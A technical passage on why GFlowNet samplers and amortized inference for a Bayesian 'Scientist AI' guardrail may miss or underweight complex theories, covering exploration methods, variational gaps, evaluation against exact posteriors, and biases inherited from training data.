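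### The odds of a first visit

Suppose D differs from A, B and C in ten of its 16 choices, training has lowered the probability of each of these ten to 0.1, and the other six are nearly certain. The sampler then produces D with probability 0.1^10, or once in ten billion draws. D should appear once in a hundred, so its coverage is one hundred-millionth.

If a sampler produces a theory with probability q, the chance of at least one visit in N draws is

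1 − (1 − q)^N

The table compares the untrained network, which writes D once in 65,536 draws, with the trained one.

| Draws | Chance of a visit, untrained network | Chance of a visit, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.6% | 0.00001% |
| 100,000 | 78% | 0.001% |
| 10 million | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 262 million | nearly 100% | 2.6% |
| 10 billion | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 30 billion | nearly 100% | 95% |

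These figures hold q fixed, although q changes during training. The row for 262 million draws matches the total used in one of the larger experiments described below. Those experiments use scores that take almost no time to compute. If scoring a theory took one second, ten billion draws would take one machine more than 300 years.

GFlowNets are guaranteed to sample in proportion to the scores only if the loss is zero on every route. A softmax gives every route some probability, so training would eventually visit all of them. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) replaces this "full support" with a more useful idea, the reachable set, which contains the objects that the current network produces with at least some minimum probability ε. The expected number of draws needed to reach an object outside this set grows as 1/ε, and so exponentially with the number of improbable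 choices on the way. One more choice of probability 0.1 would mean ten times as many draws to find D. Larger batches fit the ten billion draws into fewer updates but don't reduce their number, because every draw in a batch comes from the same network.

One visit does not repair the omission either. An update that doubled the probability of all ten choices would make D 1,024 times more frequent, but the sampler would still build it only about once in ten million draws. A replay buffer stores past theories so that training can use them again. This lets training learn more from a rare find, but the buffer cannot store a theory that the sampler has never built. When Younis and colleagues removed the buffer from their grid experiments, their methods lost coverage at almost the same rate as before and ranked in the same order.

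### Adding random choices

Trajectory balance can learn from theories of any origin, so engineers can add exploration that doesn't follow the current network. The usual method, ε-greedy exploration, makes a random choice at each step with a small probability, often 10 per cent. (This ε is not the threshold in the reachable set.)

For D, this raises the probability of each of the ten improbable choices from 0.1 to 0.14 and lowers that of each of the other six from nearly 1 to 0.95. D then appears about once in 470 million draws, which is 21 times more often but still too rare for most sampling budgets. If training had pushed the probabilities of the ten choices to zero, random choices alone would produce D about once in 14 trillion draws. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for why ε-greedy exploration fails once a sampler has nearly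 collapsed onto a few modes.

Writing one theory in ten entirely at random would be more effective here. D would then appear about once in 655,000 draws. But this works only because D is short. A 40-bit theory would appear only about once in 11 trillion draws. For many kinds of object, random assembly also produces mostly invalid results, such as programs that don't run.

The failure is easy to reproduce. In *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia, Belieni and colleagues (2026) trained a single GFlowNet, with 10 per cent of its choices made at random, on a grid of 81 by 81 squares. The sampler starts in the centre and takes 80 steps, and the reward has eight equal peaks on a circle 32 squares from the centre. An 80-step random walk typically ends only about six squares from the centre along each axis. In all five runs, the total variation distance to the target was 0.875, on a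 scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A sampler gets exactly this score if it covers one of the eight peaks perfectly and misses the other seven.

Noise can also help a great deal, though unreliably. One test in the *Boosted GFlowNets* paper is to generate short protein fragments, called peptides, that a classifier predicts will kill microbes. Without noise, a single sampler found 33 such peptides on average. With 10 per cent noise it found about 70,000, but the five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 105,000. With 30 per cent noise the average fell to about 5,000.

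### Training a second sampler on what is missing

Boosted GFlowNets replace random noise with a second network. Engineers train one sampler, freeze it, and calculate the score it implies for any given theory. They subtract that implied score from the true score and train a second sampler on the remainder.

In the running example, a first sampler that omits D implies scores of 19.20, 9.60 and 2.88 for A, B and C, and almost nothing for D. The remainders are therefore about zero for A, B and C and 0.32 for D, so a second sampler that learned them perfectly would produce only D. The system combines the two by picking each sampler with probability proportional to its learned Z. The Z values here are 31.68 and 0.32, so D makes up one per cent of the output, which is its correct share.

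The second sampler must still build D before anyone can calculate D's remainder. It has an advantage over the first because it starts with fresh parameters and A, B and C no longer attract it. This may return the search to roughly the untrained network's odds of one in 65,536, but it doesn't direct the search towards D, so a theory that a fresh network would almost never write remains missing.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested boosting on 31-by-31 grids. The new samplers, or boosters, helped most when the first sampler had missed a few large regions. On a target with two rings, the first sampler covered only the inner ring, and one booster cut the distance to the target by about 85 per cent. On a target with eight separate peaks, one booster cut the distance by 11 per cent and two cut it by 28 per cent.

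The peptide results depend on how the training loss includes the earlier sampler. One version subtracts the earlier sampler's implied score from the target, and the other adds that score to the new sampler's output. The table shows the average number of promising peptides over five runs.

| Random choices | Single sampler | One booster, subtracting | One booster, adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 2,672 | 41 |
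| 10% | 70,363 | 113,658 | 72,602 |
| 20% | 14,872 | 59,537 | 6,067 |
| 30% | 4,958 | 59,787 | 163 |

The paper's text claims an advantage for boosting in every condition, but the adding version did worse than the single sampler at the two highest noise levels. The 2,672 in the first row also has a standard deviation of 5,870, about what five runs would give if one had found nearly all the peptides. Like written theories, peptides are strings that grow symbol by symbol. But these peptides have at most ten symbols, and a classifier scores them, whereas theories are scored by how well they fit data.

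Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), the method in *Avoid What You Know*, trains a main sampler and an explorer together, whereas boosting trains its samplers one after another. The explorer earns reward only for objects that the main sampler neglects, and the main sampler trains on the output of both. The test for neglect is close to the coverage ratio. Dall'Antonia and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 in several experiments, which means a theory counts as neglected if the main sampler's implied score for it is less than a fifth of the true score. At that threshold, D would easily count as neglected, but a theory that appeared at a quarter of its proper rate would not.

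Unlike ε-greedy training, ACE gives the explorer a signal to leave A, B and C even from a batch without D, because the explorer's loss on them is positive. If both samplers have collapsed onto the same objects, the average gradient pushes the explorer towards everything outside that set. This push applies to the outside theories as a group, without favouring the good ones, and it is weak at first for the same reason that reverse-KL gradients vanish. ACE can therefore still miss an isolated theory that the explorer is unlikely to reach after leaving the known ones.

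The researchers tested ACE on grids, bit strings, peptides and packing problems, and their plots show it finding high-reward objects faster than earlier exploration methods. The bit-string task is easier than searching for theories in that its reward falls gradually with distance from the nearest target string. A nearly correct string therefore gets partial credit, whereas a program with one wrong symbol often gets none.

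### Dividing the search among many samplers

A group of samplers misses only the theories that every sampler in it misses. Suppose each of 64 samplers has a one per cent chance of finding D. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 53 per cent. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance is 99 per cent. Samplers with the same design and the same scores often miss the same theories, so the methods in two papers from October 2026 push them to differ during training.

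Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets rank the samplers. A classifier trained on their output predicts which sampler covers each object, and the loss drives lower-ranked samplers away from objects the classifier assigns to a higher-ranked one. The table gives distances to the target on the 81-by-81 grid, averaged over five runs. It includes sibling-augmented training, an older method in which a second sampler is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The middle column gives the smallest average number of peaks compatible with those distances.

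| Method | Distance, eight peaks | Peaks covered, at least | Distance, two rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sampler | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0.614 |
| Sibling-augmented | 0.824 | 1.4 | 0.689 |
| ACE | 0.495 | 4.0 | 0.599 |
| Hierarchical, eight samplers | 0.305 | 5.6 | 0.332 |

The hierarchical method does best on both targets, and Dall'Antonia and colleagues found that it also does best when every method gets the same running time. But eight cooperating samplers still appear to miss some of the eight peaks on a grid with only 6,561 squares.

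A method can also be better at finding good objects without being better at sampling them in the right proportions. In a further test on 128-bit strings, the best 200 strings found by the hierarchical method had an average reward more than three times that of the best 200 from ordinary trajectory balance. Yet ordinary trajectory balance came slightly closer to the target distribution, with a distance of 0.168 against 0.175. Rankings of the best 200 objects would also give little information about D, whose score is low.

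The classifier introduces a new way to miss a theory because it assigns every theory to a sampler, including theories that no sampler has built. If D's text looks much like A's, the classifier may assign D to the sampler that covers A. If that sampler has the top rank, the loss would drive all the others away from D, leaving only the sampler that already fails to produce it. The researchers prove that the combined samplers reproduce the target if their regions cover the whole space, but they don't prove that training achieves this coverage.

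Mixture of GFlowNets also uses a classifier, but without ranks. The classifier divides each object's full reward among the samplers. In an extended version, samplers also exchange objects that fall in each other's regions. In a check with four samplers and 1,024 equal modes, each sampler concentrated on its own scattered subset, and the weighted mixture covered all the modes almost evenly. The learned weights can therefore be accurate when the samplers together reach every mode.

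Younis and colleagues compared methods on a plant-breeding task with 1,024 optimal genotypes, giving each method 262 million draws in total. With 64 samplers, the extended version found 39 per cent of the optima. Independent samplers found 31 per cent, and samplers that pooled their gradients found 20 per cent. The basic version, without the exchange of objects, did no better than independent samplers.

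These numbers look worse given how small the task is. A genotype here consists of 20 yes-or-no positions, so only about a million exist, and the sampler was allowed an average of 250 draws per genotype. A program that checked every genotype once would have found all the optima with a fraction of the work. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the optima have unequal rewards and a perfect sampler would produce some of them rarely. But it shows that a trained sampler's draws can fall far short of a thorough search.

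The method also has trouble with isolated modes. On a ten-dimensional grid with 1,023 tiny, widely separated spikes, adding samplers did not help, because the difficulty was reaching any spike. Only a rival method, which randomly mutates the weights of a population of networks, found every spike, and only with populations of up to eight. The closest equivalent is a theory with no promising neighbours, and dividing the search among samplers does little to find one.

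### Exploring where the network is uncertain

A different approach tries to measure the sampler's uncertainty. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) adds a small module whose output depends on a random input. Where the training data determine the right choice, the output should barely change with this input. Where they don't, different random inputs lead to different choices, so the sampler tries more possibilities. The paper's enhanced version randomly picks one of a set of fixed, untrained networks and lets it influence the choices.

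The enhanced version found all four modes of an 8-by-8 grid within 16,000 draws and all four modes of a 16-by-16 grid within 32,000. An ordinary GFlowNet and an earlier uncertainty-based method had trouble doing this, and the unenhanced version did poorly on the larger grid. These tests are very small, with 250 draws per square on the first grid and 125 on the second. The enhanced version also reportedly did better than an ordinary GFlowNet at generating structured sequences.

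The approach depends on the network being uncertain where it may be wrong. If training on A, B and C has led all the network's variants to reject D's opening choice, the system will treat their agreement as certainty. It would therefore miss a theory that the network confidently but wrongly rejects early in the theory's construction.

### Guessing theories that nobody has scored

In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues concede that no finite search can guarantee finding every theory. They hope that generalisation will lead the network to good theories it hasn't visited, and they count this as an advantage over MCMC. Their training can also include theories that people have already written down.

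One of the grid tasks in *Mixture of GFlowNets* partially tests the claim about generalisation. Its modes follow a parity rule. When a mode's coordinates are written in binary, each binary place has an even number of ones across the coordinates. The modes don't cluster, and nearby points don't indicate where they are, but a network that learned the rule from a few modes could predict the rest. This task resembles a space of theories more than the other tasks do, because a good theory can also depend on how distant parts fit together.

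In the standard configuration that Younis and colleagues describe, one point in 16 satisfies the full rule, so random guesses would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. In one set of runs, two independent samplers found about 91 million different modes in at most 262 million draws, so at least 35 per cent of their draws hit a mode that neither had visited before. If those runs used the standard configuration, the samplers found unvisited modes at more than five times the rate expected from random guessing. The runs used a variant of trajectory balance that also checks parts of each route, and with that loss the mixture method had no clear advantage over independent samplers on this task.

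This is evidence that a GFlowNet can generalise to modes it has never seen. But the samplers found only about 0.13 per cent of the roughly 69 billion modes in that configuration. The count doesn't show whether they learned the whole rule or a special case of it, such as keeping certain coordinates equal. The hidden rule is also the same everywhere, which makes the task unusually favourable to generalisation.

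Scientific theories share patterns. If D were A with one extra mechanism, and similar additions had improved other theories the network visited in training, the network might well propose D without having visited it. None of the five exploration papers tests this on programs or causal graphs scored against data, although other researchers have used GFlowNets to infer causal graphs. The network is much less likely to propose a theory that breaks the pattern of the successful ones.

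Generalisation can also make an omission worse. Suppose a thousand theories begin with the same few symbols, D is the only good one among them, and the sampler has tried 50 of the others. The network learns from those 50 failures that theories with this beginning are bad, so it lowers the probability of the beginning. The sampler then proposes all theories that start this way less often, including D.

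## Why complex theories get too little weight

A sampler can visit a theory in training and still give it too little weight, and complex theories are most at risk. Part of their low weight is correct. In the running example, D's prior is 64 times smaller than A's, and a perfect sampler would reproduce that penalty exactly. Anything D loses beyond this is an excess penalty, and only the excess lowers D's coverage, because the posterior already includes the prior's penalty.

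### The penalty a complex theory deserves

Most of the deserved penalty comes from the prior, and the size of the penalty depends on the language used to write theories down. Suppose D relies on a mechanism that takes six bits to spell out, and a second language has a two-bit name for it. In the second language, D's description shrinks from 16 bits to 12, and if the other three descriptions stay the same length, D's posterior rises from 0.01 to 0.14. In a language that needs 20 bits to describe D, its posterior falls to 0.0006.

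A standard result in algorithmic information theory limits this effect. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs from any other through a translator of fixed length, so a theory's shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. But this limit is loose, because even a 20-bit translator would let the prior change by a factor of about a million, and real translators are much longer. A theory's penalty can therefore be called "deserved" only relative to a stated language.

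The likelihood contains a second deserved penalty, for adjustable parameters. When a theory leaves some numbers open, its likelihood is an average over their possible values, known as the marginal likelihood. A theory with many open numbers can fit many different datasets, so it gives each of them less probability. For large samples, the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) approximates the result:

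ln P(data | T) ≈ ln(best achievable fit) − (d / 2) × ln N

Here d is the number of adjustable dimensions and N is the number of observations. With 100 observations, each extra dimension lowers the theory's log weight by 2.3 nats, which divides its weight by ten.

It is easy to penalize a complex theory too heavily by counting too many dimensions. Geiger, Heckerman and Meek (2013), in *Asymptotic Model Selection for Directed Networks with Hidden Variables*, argue that d should count only the dimensions that affect the observable variables. In a network with hidden causes, this can be fewer than the number of parameters. If an engineer also counts two redundant parameters, the network's weight is wrongly reduced by another factor of 100 at N = 100.

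*Bayesian Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts* (2012) shows the proper balance between fit and complexity on a toy dataset. It combines small models, called experts, and the score peaks at three experts. The score is much lower with two because the fit is poor, and it falls gradually beyond three because the complexity penalty outweighs the better fit. However, the score was a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and such bounds can penalize complexity too much.

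### Likelihoods that come out too low

So far in the example, D's likelihood has been a known number, 0.32. The likelihood of a theory about the world at large is rarely known, because the theory involves many things nobody observed, and its likelihood is a sum over all the ways those things could have been. Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI's inference machine to estimate this sum, and they predict that it will underestimate the likelihood of theories that require a lot of computation. Such theories are often very detailed and give high probability to only a few configurations of the observed variables. An inference machine with limited computing power may fail to identify those configurations.

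A common method of estimation shows the size of the effect. Write h for the hidden facts and r(h) for a network's guess at their distribution. Then

ln P(data | T) = average over r of [ln P(data, h | T) − ln r(h)] + KL(r ‖ P(h | data, T))

The first term on the right is the variational lower bound, also called the ELBO, which a computer can estimate. The second is the gap, which is never negative, so the bound never exceeds the true value. If engineers use the bound in place of the true value, the theory's weight falls by a factor of e^gap.

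Suppose 20 settings of D's hidden facts explain the data equally well, and the network finds only one of them. The gap is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so D's weight falls 20-fold and its posterior drops from 0.01 to 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.001, Bengio's strict safety rule would now allow the harmful action. The incomplete search lowers D's weight as much as making its description 4.3 bits longer would.

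Only differences between gaps matter. If A, B and C also lost 3 nats each, rescaling would restore the correct posterior. *Variational Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models Using Partially Noncentered Parametrizations* (2012) uses the bound to compute approximate model probabilities and notes that it is often tight, but comparing theories requires it to be equally tight for all of them.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, published figures that show how badly this can fail. A variational autoencoder combines a model that generates each image from a few hidden numbers with a network that estimates those numbers. They trained one model of handwritten digits using a simple bell curve for the network's estimate and another using a more flexible distribution. Their best estimates of the average log likelihood per image were −89.80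 for the first model and −88.94 for the second, so the second fits slightly better. But when they scored both models with the best possible bell curve for each image, the results were −91.23 and −113.54. Someone limited to bell curves would therefore prefer the worse model by 22 nats per image, a factor of about five billion.

The models in this experiment were trained alongside their guessing networks, and Cremer and colleagues conclude that a model adapts to the approximation used to train it. This adaptation is the selection effect that Bengio and colleagues predict, though at a small scale and in a different kind of model.

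More data may not help. If each observation has its own hidden facts, the gaps add up, so a gap of 0.03 nats per observation becomes 3 nats over 100 observations. Suppose D truly fits better than A by 0.02 nats per observation but loses 0.03 to the approximation. Each new observation then makes D look worse compared with A, when it should make D look better.

On the other side, *Consistency of Variational Bayes Inference for Estimation and Model Selection in Mixtures* (2018) proves that choosing a mixture model by its lower bound comes close to the best possible balance between the error from a model that is too simple and the error from estimating too many parameters. But this guarantee covers only the chosen model. A theory sampler must also give the right weights to theories that come second or fourth, and the theorem can hold even when D has a twentieth of its proper weight.

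The bound can only make the estimated likelihood too low, whereas a network that outputs a likelihood directly could also guess too high. If that network's limited accuracy blurs a theory's predictions, the observed data will seem less probable under a theory that predicted them sharply and correctly, and more probable under one that was sharply wrong. Detailed theories that fit well would therefore still have their likelihoods lowered the most.

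The error could also compound in the 2025 design, because the inference machine trains on the world model's samples. If the inference machine's estimate of D's likelihood is too low, the world model samples D less often, the inference machine trains on D less, and its next estimate may be worse. Bengio and colleagues do not describe this loop, but it follows from how the two components train each other.

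### Small errors over many steps

Long theories can get too little weight even when every likelihood is exact, because a sampler builds a theory step by step and the errors multiply. If each correct choice gets 99 per cent of the probability it should have, a theory built in n steps gets 0.99ⁿ of the probability it should have.

| Steps | Share of the correct probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
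| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Only a systematic shortfall has this effect. Random errors of about one per cent, up as often as down, would mostly cancel. After 200 steps the probability would typically be off by a factor of only 1.15 in either direction.

A sampler that is slightly too likely to stop would systematically undersample complex theories. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) describes a sampler that builds causal graphs one arrow at a time, with a separate output for the probability of stopping. If that output were one percentage point too high at every step, every large graph would lose probability and the small ones would gain it.

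The training objective affects how easy the error is to see. Trajectory balance checks a whole route at once, so a 200-step theory with 13 per cent of its proper probability has a large loss, about 4. Deleu and colleagues used detailed balance, which compares a graph with the same graph plus one arrow. A one per cent error at one step adds only 0.0001 to the loss, and 200 such errors add 0.02. The loss could therefore be very close to zero at every step while long theories were still sampled far too rarely.

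da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, offer a remedy that separates short objects from long ones. They divide the objects into classes, for example by length, and train one component for each class. The program removes any choice that would lead a component out of its class, so the component for long objects cannot stop early. As with boosting, each component's learned Z sets its share of the final output.

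In the simplest test, the sampler counts up from 1 and can stop at any number up to 256. The target has one peak near the bottom of the range and one near the top. An ordinary GFlowNet needed more than three times as many training steps as the divided version to reach a comparable fit. On a set-building task, the divided version needed less than half the iterations to reach the same accuracy, with almost no extra running time.

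The training scheme also protects classes with little total probability. It chooses classes mostly by their learned share, but makes some choices uniformly at random. If there were two classes, with D alone in the long one, and a tenth of the choices were uniform, about 6 per cent of the training draws would go to D's class, although D's posterior probability is only 1 per cent. However, the engineer must choose the division by hand, and da Silva and colleagues prove that for some divisions, determining whether a half-built object can still end in its class is computationally intractable. Division by length avoids that problem.

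### One network for many problems

Amortized inference adds another source of error because one network has to serve many cases. Cremer and colleagues split the inference gap, the total divergence between a network's answer and the true posterior, into two parts. The approximation gap would remain even if each case got the best answer of the permitted form. The amortization gap is the additional error from using a shared network to produce the answers. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates out a third part, the optimization gap, which arises when training stops short of the best shared network.

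Cremer and colleagues measured the first two parts on three sets of images. The table gives their results for the bell-curve guess, in nats per image.

| Images | Total gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap with a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.77 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Clothing | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Simplified photographs | 52.22 | 37.47 | Not tested |

The amortization gap is about half of the total on the digits and nearly three quarters on the photographs, so sharing does more damage on harder images. A larger network reduces the gap but does not close it. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) agrees that too little capacity widens the gap, but argues that a network with too much can overfit its training cases and do worse on new ones.

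The results of Mittal and colleagues are more mixed. On one of the easiest tasks, estimating the centre of a bell curve in 100 dimensions, their best network had a prediction error of 102.5, against 102.4 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that starts afresh on each dataset. On linear regression with 100 input variables, the best network's error was 28.7, against 18.7 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On a nonlinear regression with 25 inputs, which sounds harder, the two were close again. The accuracy lost by sharing one network across datasets varies from task to task, but not in simple proportion to difficulty.

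Training minimises an average loss, so a network with limited capacity does best by fitting the common cases first, and theories that few datasets support can get too little weight. If only ten of 1,000 datasets support a theory like D, restoring D in those ten reduces the reverse KL by 0.01 nats each, or 0.1 nats in total. Improving the other 990 by 0.001 nats each reduces the total by 0.99 nats. If the network cannot do both, training will favour improving the 990.

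Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth, regular functions before irregular ones, may have the same effect. If D becomes plausible only under an unusual combination of observations, the correct rule for proposing it is irregular, and the network will probably learn that rule late or not at all.

A function that is simple for a network need not correspond to a simple theory. A network might generate a 200-step theory with a repeating structure more easily than a short theory that fits only in odd circumstances. Simplicity bias could even give some long theories too much weight. Its effect on theory samplers is a conjecture, whereas researchers have measured the amortization gap directly, though only in other kinds of model.

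Extra computation on individual cases can reduce the gap. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes starting from the shared network's answer and refining it separately for each data point. In a theory sampler, this could correct D's likelihood once something had proposed D.

### When a cheap theory is good enough

Bengio and colleagues think the preference for theories that require little computation has a benefit as well as a drawback. Quantum physics covers all of chemistry in principle, but nobody can use its equations directly on large molecules. Latent Space's *The Scientist and the Simulator* puts the practical limit for solving them at tens of atoms. Chemical theories are less general and less accurate, but scientists can compute predictions from them. An approximate posterior that relies on chemistry for large molecules and quantum physics for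 small ones would make better predictions than one that always relied on quantum physics and then failed to compute its consequences.

Materials scientists routinely give up some accuracy to make calculations faster. As titotal explains in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, density functional theory tracks the density of electrons at each point instead of tracking every electron, and can give reasonable results for hundreds of atoms within seconds. But it replaces part of the exact equation with an approximate term, and no known version of that term is perfectly accurate.

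Bengio and colleagues also see a safety benefit, because a theory that requires more computation than is needed to explain the data, such as one with a hidden agenda built in, would be at a great disadvantage. They accept that the choice of theory has to depend on context, since a theory that requires little computation may hold only within its own domain.

The defence works for chemistry because the simpler theory approximates the complex one. The two agree on most questions about molecules, so the sampler loses little by dropping quantum physics. No simpler theory approximates D in this way. A, B and C are simpler, but they all predict no harm, so no reweighting among them can produce the right answer. The excess penalty is tolerable when some simpler theory gives roughly the same probability for the event in question, but dangerous when only the complex theory predicts it.

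Adding a summary of D that takes little compute to evaluate would help. Suppose a theory D′ has 17 bits, a likelihood of 0.28 and the same prediction of harm as D, and the computer can evaluate it exactly. With both theories in the set, the correct probability of harm is 0.014. If D still loses 3 nats, the estimate is 0.005. This is about a third of the correct probability, but it is ten times the estimate without D′ and high enough to trigger an alarm under many thresholds.

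Some processes may have no short summary. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate them step by step. It notes that science has concentrated on aspects of the world that allow shortcuts, and that irreducibility sometimes appears unexpectedly. An accident that arises from a long chain of interactions could be irreducible in this sense. Ordinary data would not show that it was coming, because simple theories would fit the data well until it happened.

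### Tests against the exact posterior

Testing whether a sampler gives too little weight to complex theories requires knowing the correct weights. A computer can calculate these for small causal graphs. With five variables, there are 29,281 possible graphs without cycles, few enough to score them all.

In 2022, for each of 20 random five-variable networks, Deleu and colleagues generated 100 observations, trained their GFlowNet, and compared the result with the exact posterior. The GFlowNet's estimates correlated strongly with the exact values for the probability of each arrow, of each directed path, and of each variable belonging to another's Markov blanket (its parents, its children, and its children's other parents).

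This is good evidence that a GFlowNet can learn a posterior over theories, but weak evidence that it weights complex ones correctly. The probability of an arrow is an average over graphs of every size, so errors on large graphs can have little effect on it. If an arrow occurred only in D, dropping D would move one point on the plot from 0.01 to zero and hardly change the correlation.

The same paper includes an indirect check that uses 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. The reference is a graph with 17 arrows that earlier biologists drew up. The table shows, for each method, the average number of arrows in its graphs and the average number of corrections needed to turn them into the reference.

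| Method | Average arrows | Average corrections |
|---|---|---|
| BCD Nets (variational) | 4.14 | 18.14 |
| Bootstrap PC (resampling) | 7.83 | 20.65 |
| MC³ (MCMC) | 10.96 | 22.66 |
| GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 |
| DiBS (variational) | 12.62 | 23.32 |

The GFlowNet's graphs are about as complex as those from MCMC, so they show no sign of an excess penalty on complexity, although MCMC is only approximate. On a second dataset, which included interventions, the GFlowNet's graphs had more arrows than MCMC's (30.7 against 26.0). BCD Nets, by contrast, returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples, both sparse.

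Yet BCD Nets have the best score in the last column. Sparse graphs score so well on this measure that an empty graph, which needs only 17 corrections, would beat every method in the table. In general, a method that always omits an arrow with probability below one half will need fewer corrections on average than the exact posterior, which includes that arrow some of the time. Researchers who choose samplers by this measure are therefore likely to favor ones that omit complex theories.

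Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, confirm that the usual measures are unreliable. They ran several methods, including one based on GFlowNets, on five-variable problems and compared eight measures with the distance to the true posterior. When there were only about as many observations as variables, the measures' rankings of the methods did not correlate with the rankings by distance. The true posterior itself scored worse than its approximations. Agreement was much better with far more data. They also point out that the likelihood of held-out data, another common measure, favours graphs with more arrows, so it errs in the opposite direction.

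Newer work has mostly changed the methods without filling this gap in the evidence. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a trained network only to predict likelihoods and searches for the graph by conventional optimisation. It describes the theoretical properties of fully amortized methods as poorly understood. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) narrows the search to graphs with a simplified, low-rank structure, so a true graph outside that structure would get no weight. Its estimate also matches the posterior only if the family of distributions is flexible enough.

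da Silva and colleagues come closest to a test by complexity. They sampled causal graphs that allow for hidden common causes, divided them by number of arrows, and found that the division improved both exploration and the speed of learning. This suggests that ordinary training handles the different sizes unevenly. But their main results give total errors, without a separate figure for each size.

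A search found no studies that break down the errors by the complexity of the theory. Researchers could easily do this for five variables by grouping the 29,281 graphs by number of arrows and, for each group, dividing the sampler's total probability by the exact total. If the ratio fell as the number of arrows rose, the sampler would be penalizing complex graphs too much, because the exact posterior already includes the penalty they deserve.

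Even that test could miss the effects described above. A five-variable graph has at most ten arrows, so a one per cent shortfall per step would leave at least 90 per cent of the correct probability. Deleu and colleagues also calculated the marginal likelihood with an exact formula, so it could not be underestimated. On graphs with 50 variables and about 100 arrows, they reported more variable results, which they attributed partly to the network underfitting. They also found training harder with more data. At that size, nobody can enumerate the graphs to see which ones the sampler misses.

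## Omissions inherited from training data

A network with random weights outputs a given 40-bit theory about once in a trillion draws. Engineers can make this search much shorter by starting from a language model, which already produces readable explanations in most fields. The short-term plan for the Scientist AI is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses for a guardrail. The long-term plan is to train a network from scratch on a Bayesian objective, partly so that it doesn't imitate people, but that network would also learn about the world largely from human text.

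A language model learns to predict text, so before any fine-tuning it proposes explanations roughly as often as people write them, and rarely proposes those that people rarely write.

### Frequency and fashion in the corpus

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The loss is the average of −ln q over that text, which equals the forward KL towards the text's distribution plus a constant. Forward KL penalises missed modes heavily, so pretraining is a good way to learn a distribution that contains rare items. But the model learns the distribution of human writing, which can be far from the posterior.

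Suppose the corpus contains 10,000 passages that explain the data in the running example. Of these, 6,000 give theory A, 3,460 give B, 480 give C and 60 give D. A model that matched these frequencies would propose D with probability 0.006. D's posterior probability is 0.01, so its coverage would be 0.6. This shortfall is mild, but it could grow. If websites copied A another 100,000 times, D's probability would fall to about 0.0005, even though the evidence had not changed. Some of those copies may come from earlier language models.

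A theory can also appear in training data more often than its plausibility warrants. Teachers and historians still write about the theory that heat is a fluid, though physicists have abandoned it. An estimator can reject such a theory after the model proposes it.

Including the data in the prompt helps, because the model then favours explanations that people gave for similar data. But someone must already have explained similar data in that way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes linguistic plausibility as only weakly connected to truth, and recommends separating the generation of hypotheses from their acceptance, as LawZero's designs do.

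### Null results

D may be a theory about an absence, for example that the action is harmful because a safety device has no effect under certain conditions. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared hypotheses that scientists and language models gave for the same papers. Models trained to reason before answering covered a wider range of ideas than other models, but rarely proposed that an effect was absent. The paper's simplest explanation is that scientists are much more likely to theorise about and publish associations than non-associations.

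If two thirds of the 60 passages about D had never been published, 20 would remain, and D's coverage would fall from 0.6 to about 0.2.

Publication bias also distorts the data an estimator uses to score theories. Imagine 20 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. On average, one study finds the effect and 19 do not. If journals publish every positive result and a tenth of the null results, the literature will contain one positive study and about two null ones. An estimator that took this literature at face value would give the null theory too low a likelihood. Even an exact posterior computed from the published data would be wrong, and the coverage ratio would not reveal the error, because it compares the sampler with that posterior. A theory that also modelled publication bias could partly correct the error by predicting that null results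 would be missing.

### Removing hazardous text

Developers may remove text about dangerous subjects, such as how to grow pathogens or make explosives, from a model's training data to stop users from learning how to cause harm. But a passage on how a chemical process can explode is useful both for sabotage and for a guardrail that must recognise an explosion risk.

If such a filter removed 90 per cent of the passages about D and no other passages, two passages about D would remain. The model would propose D about once in 5,000 draws, with a coverage of 0.02. The filter could also remove the observations that support D, so an estimator trained on the same text might score D too low as well.

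The loss may be smaller if D follows from ordinary chemistry, because the model could reconstruct it from the remaining texts. The size of the effect is uncertain because the argument is based on how filters work, not on experiments on hypothesis generation. Training the guardrail on unfiltered text and restricting who can query it could reduce the effect, but would mean keeping a model with dangerous knowledge.

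The network's omission of D is a blind spot even though the developers filter the training data deliberately, because training doesn't select the network for the effects of leaving D out. The filter does make deliberate omissions by a network harder to detect, because the theories it removes are disproportionately dangerous.

### Preference tuning and typical answers

After pretraining, developers usually tune a language model on human judgements of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text and that this "typicality bias" narrows the model's output. They write the reward as

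R(T) = quality(T) + α × ln π(T)

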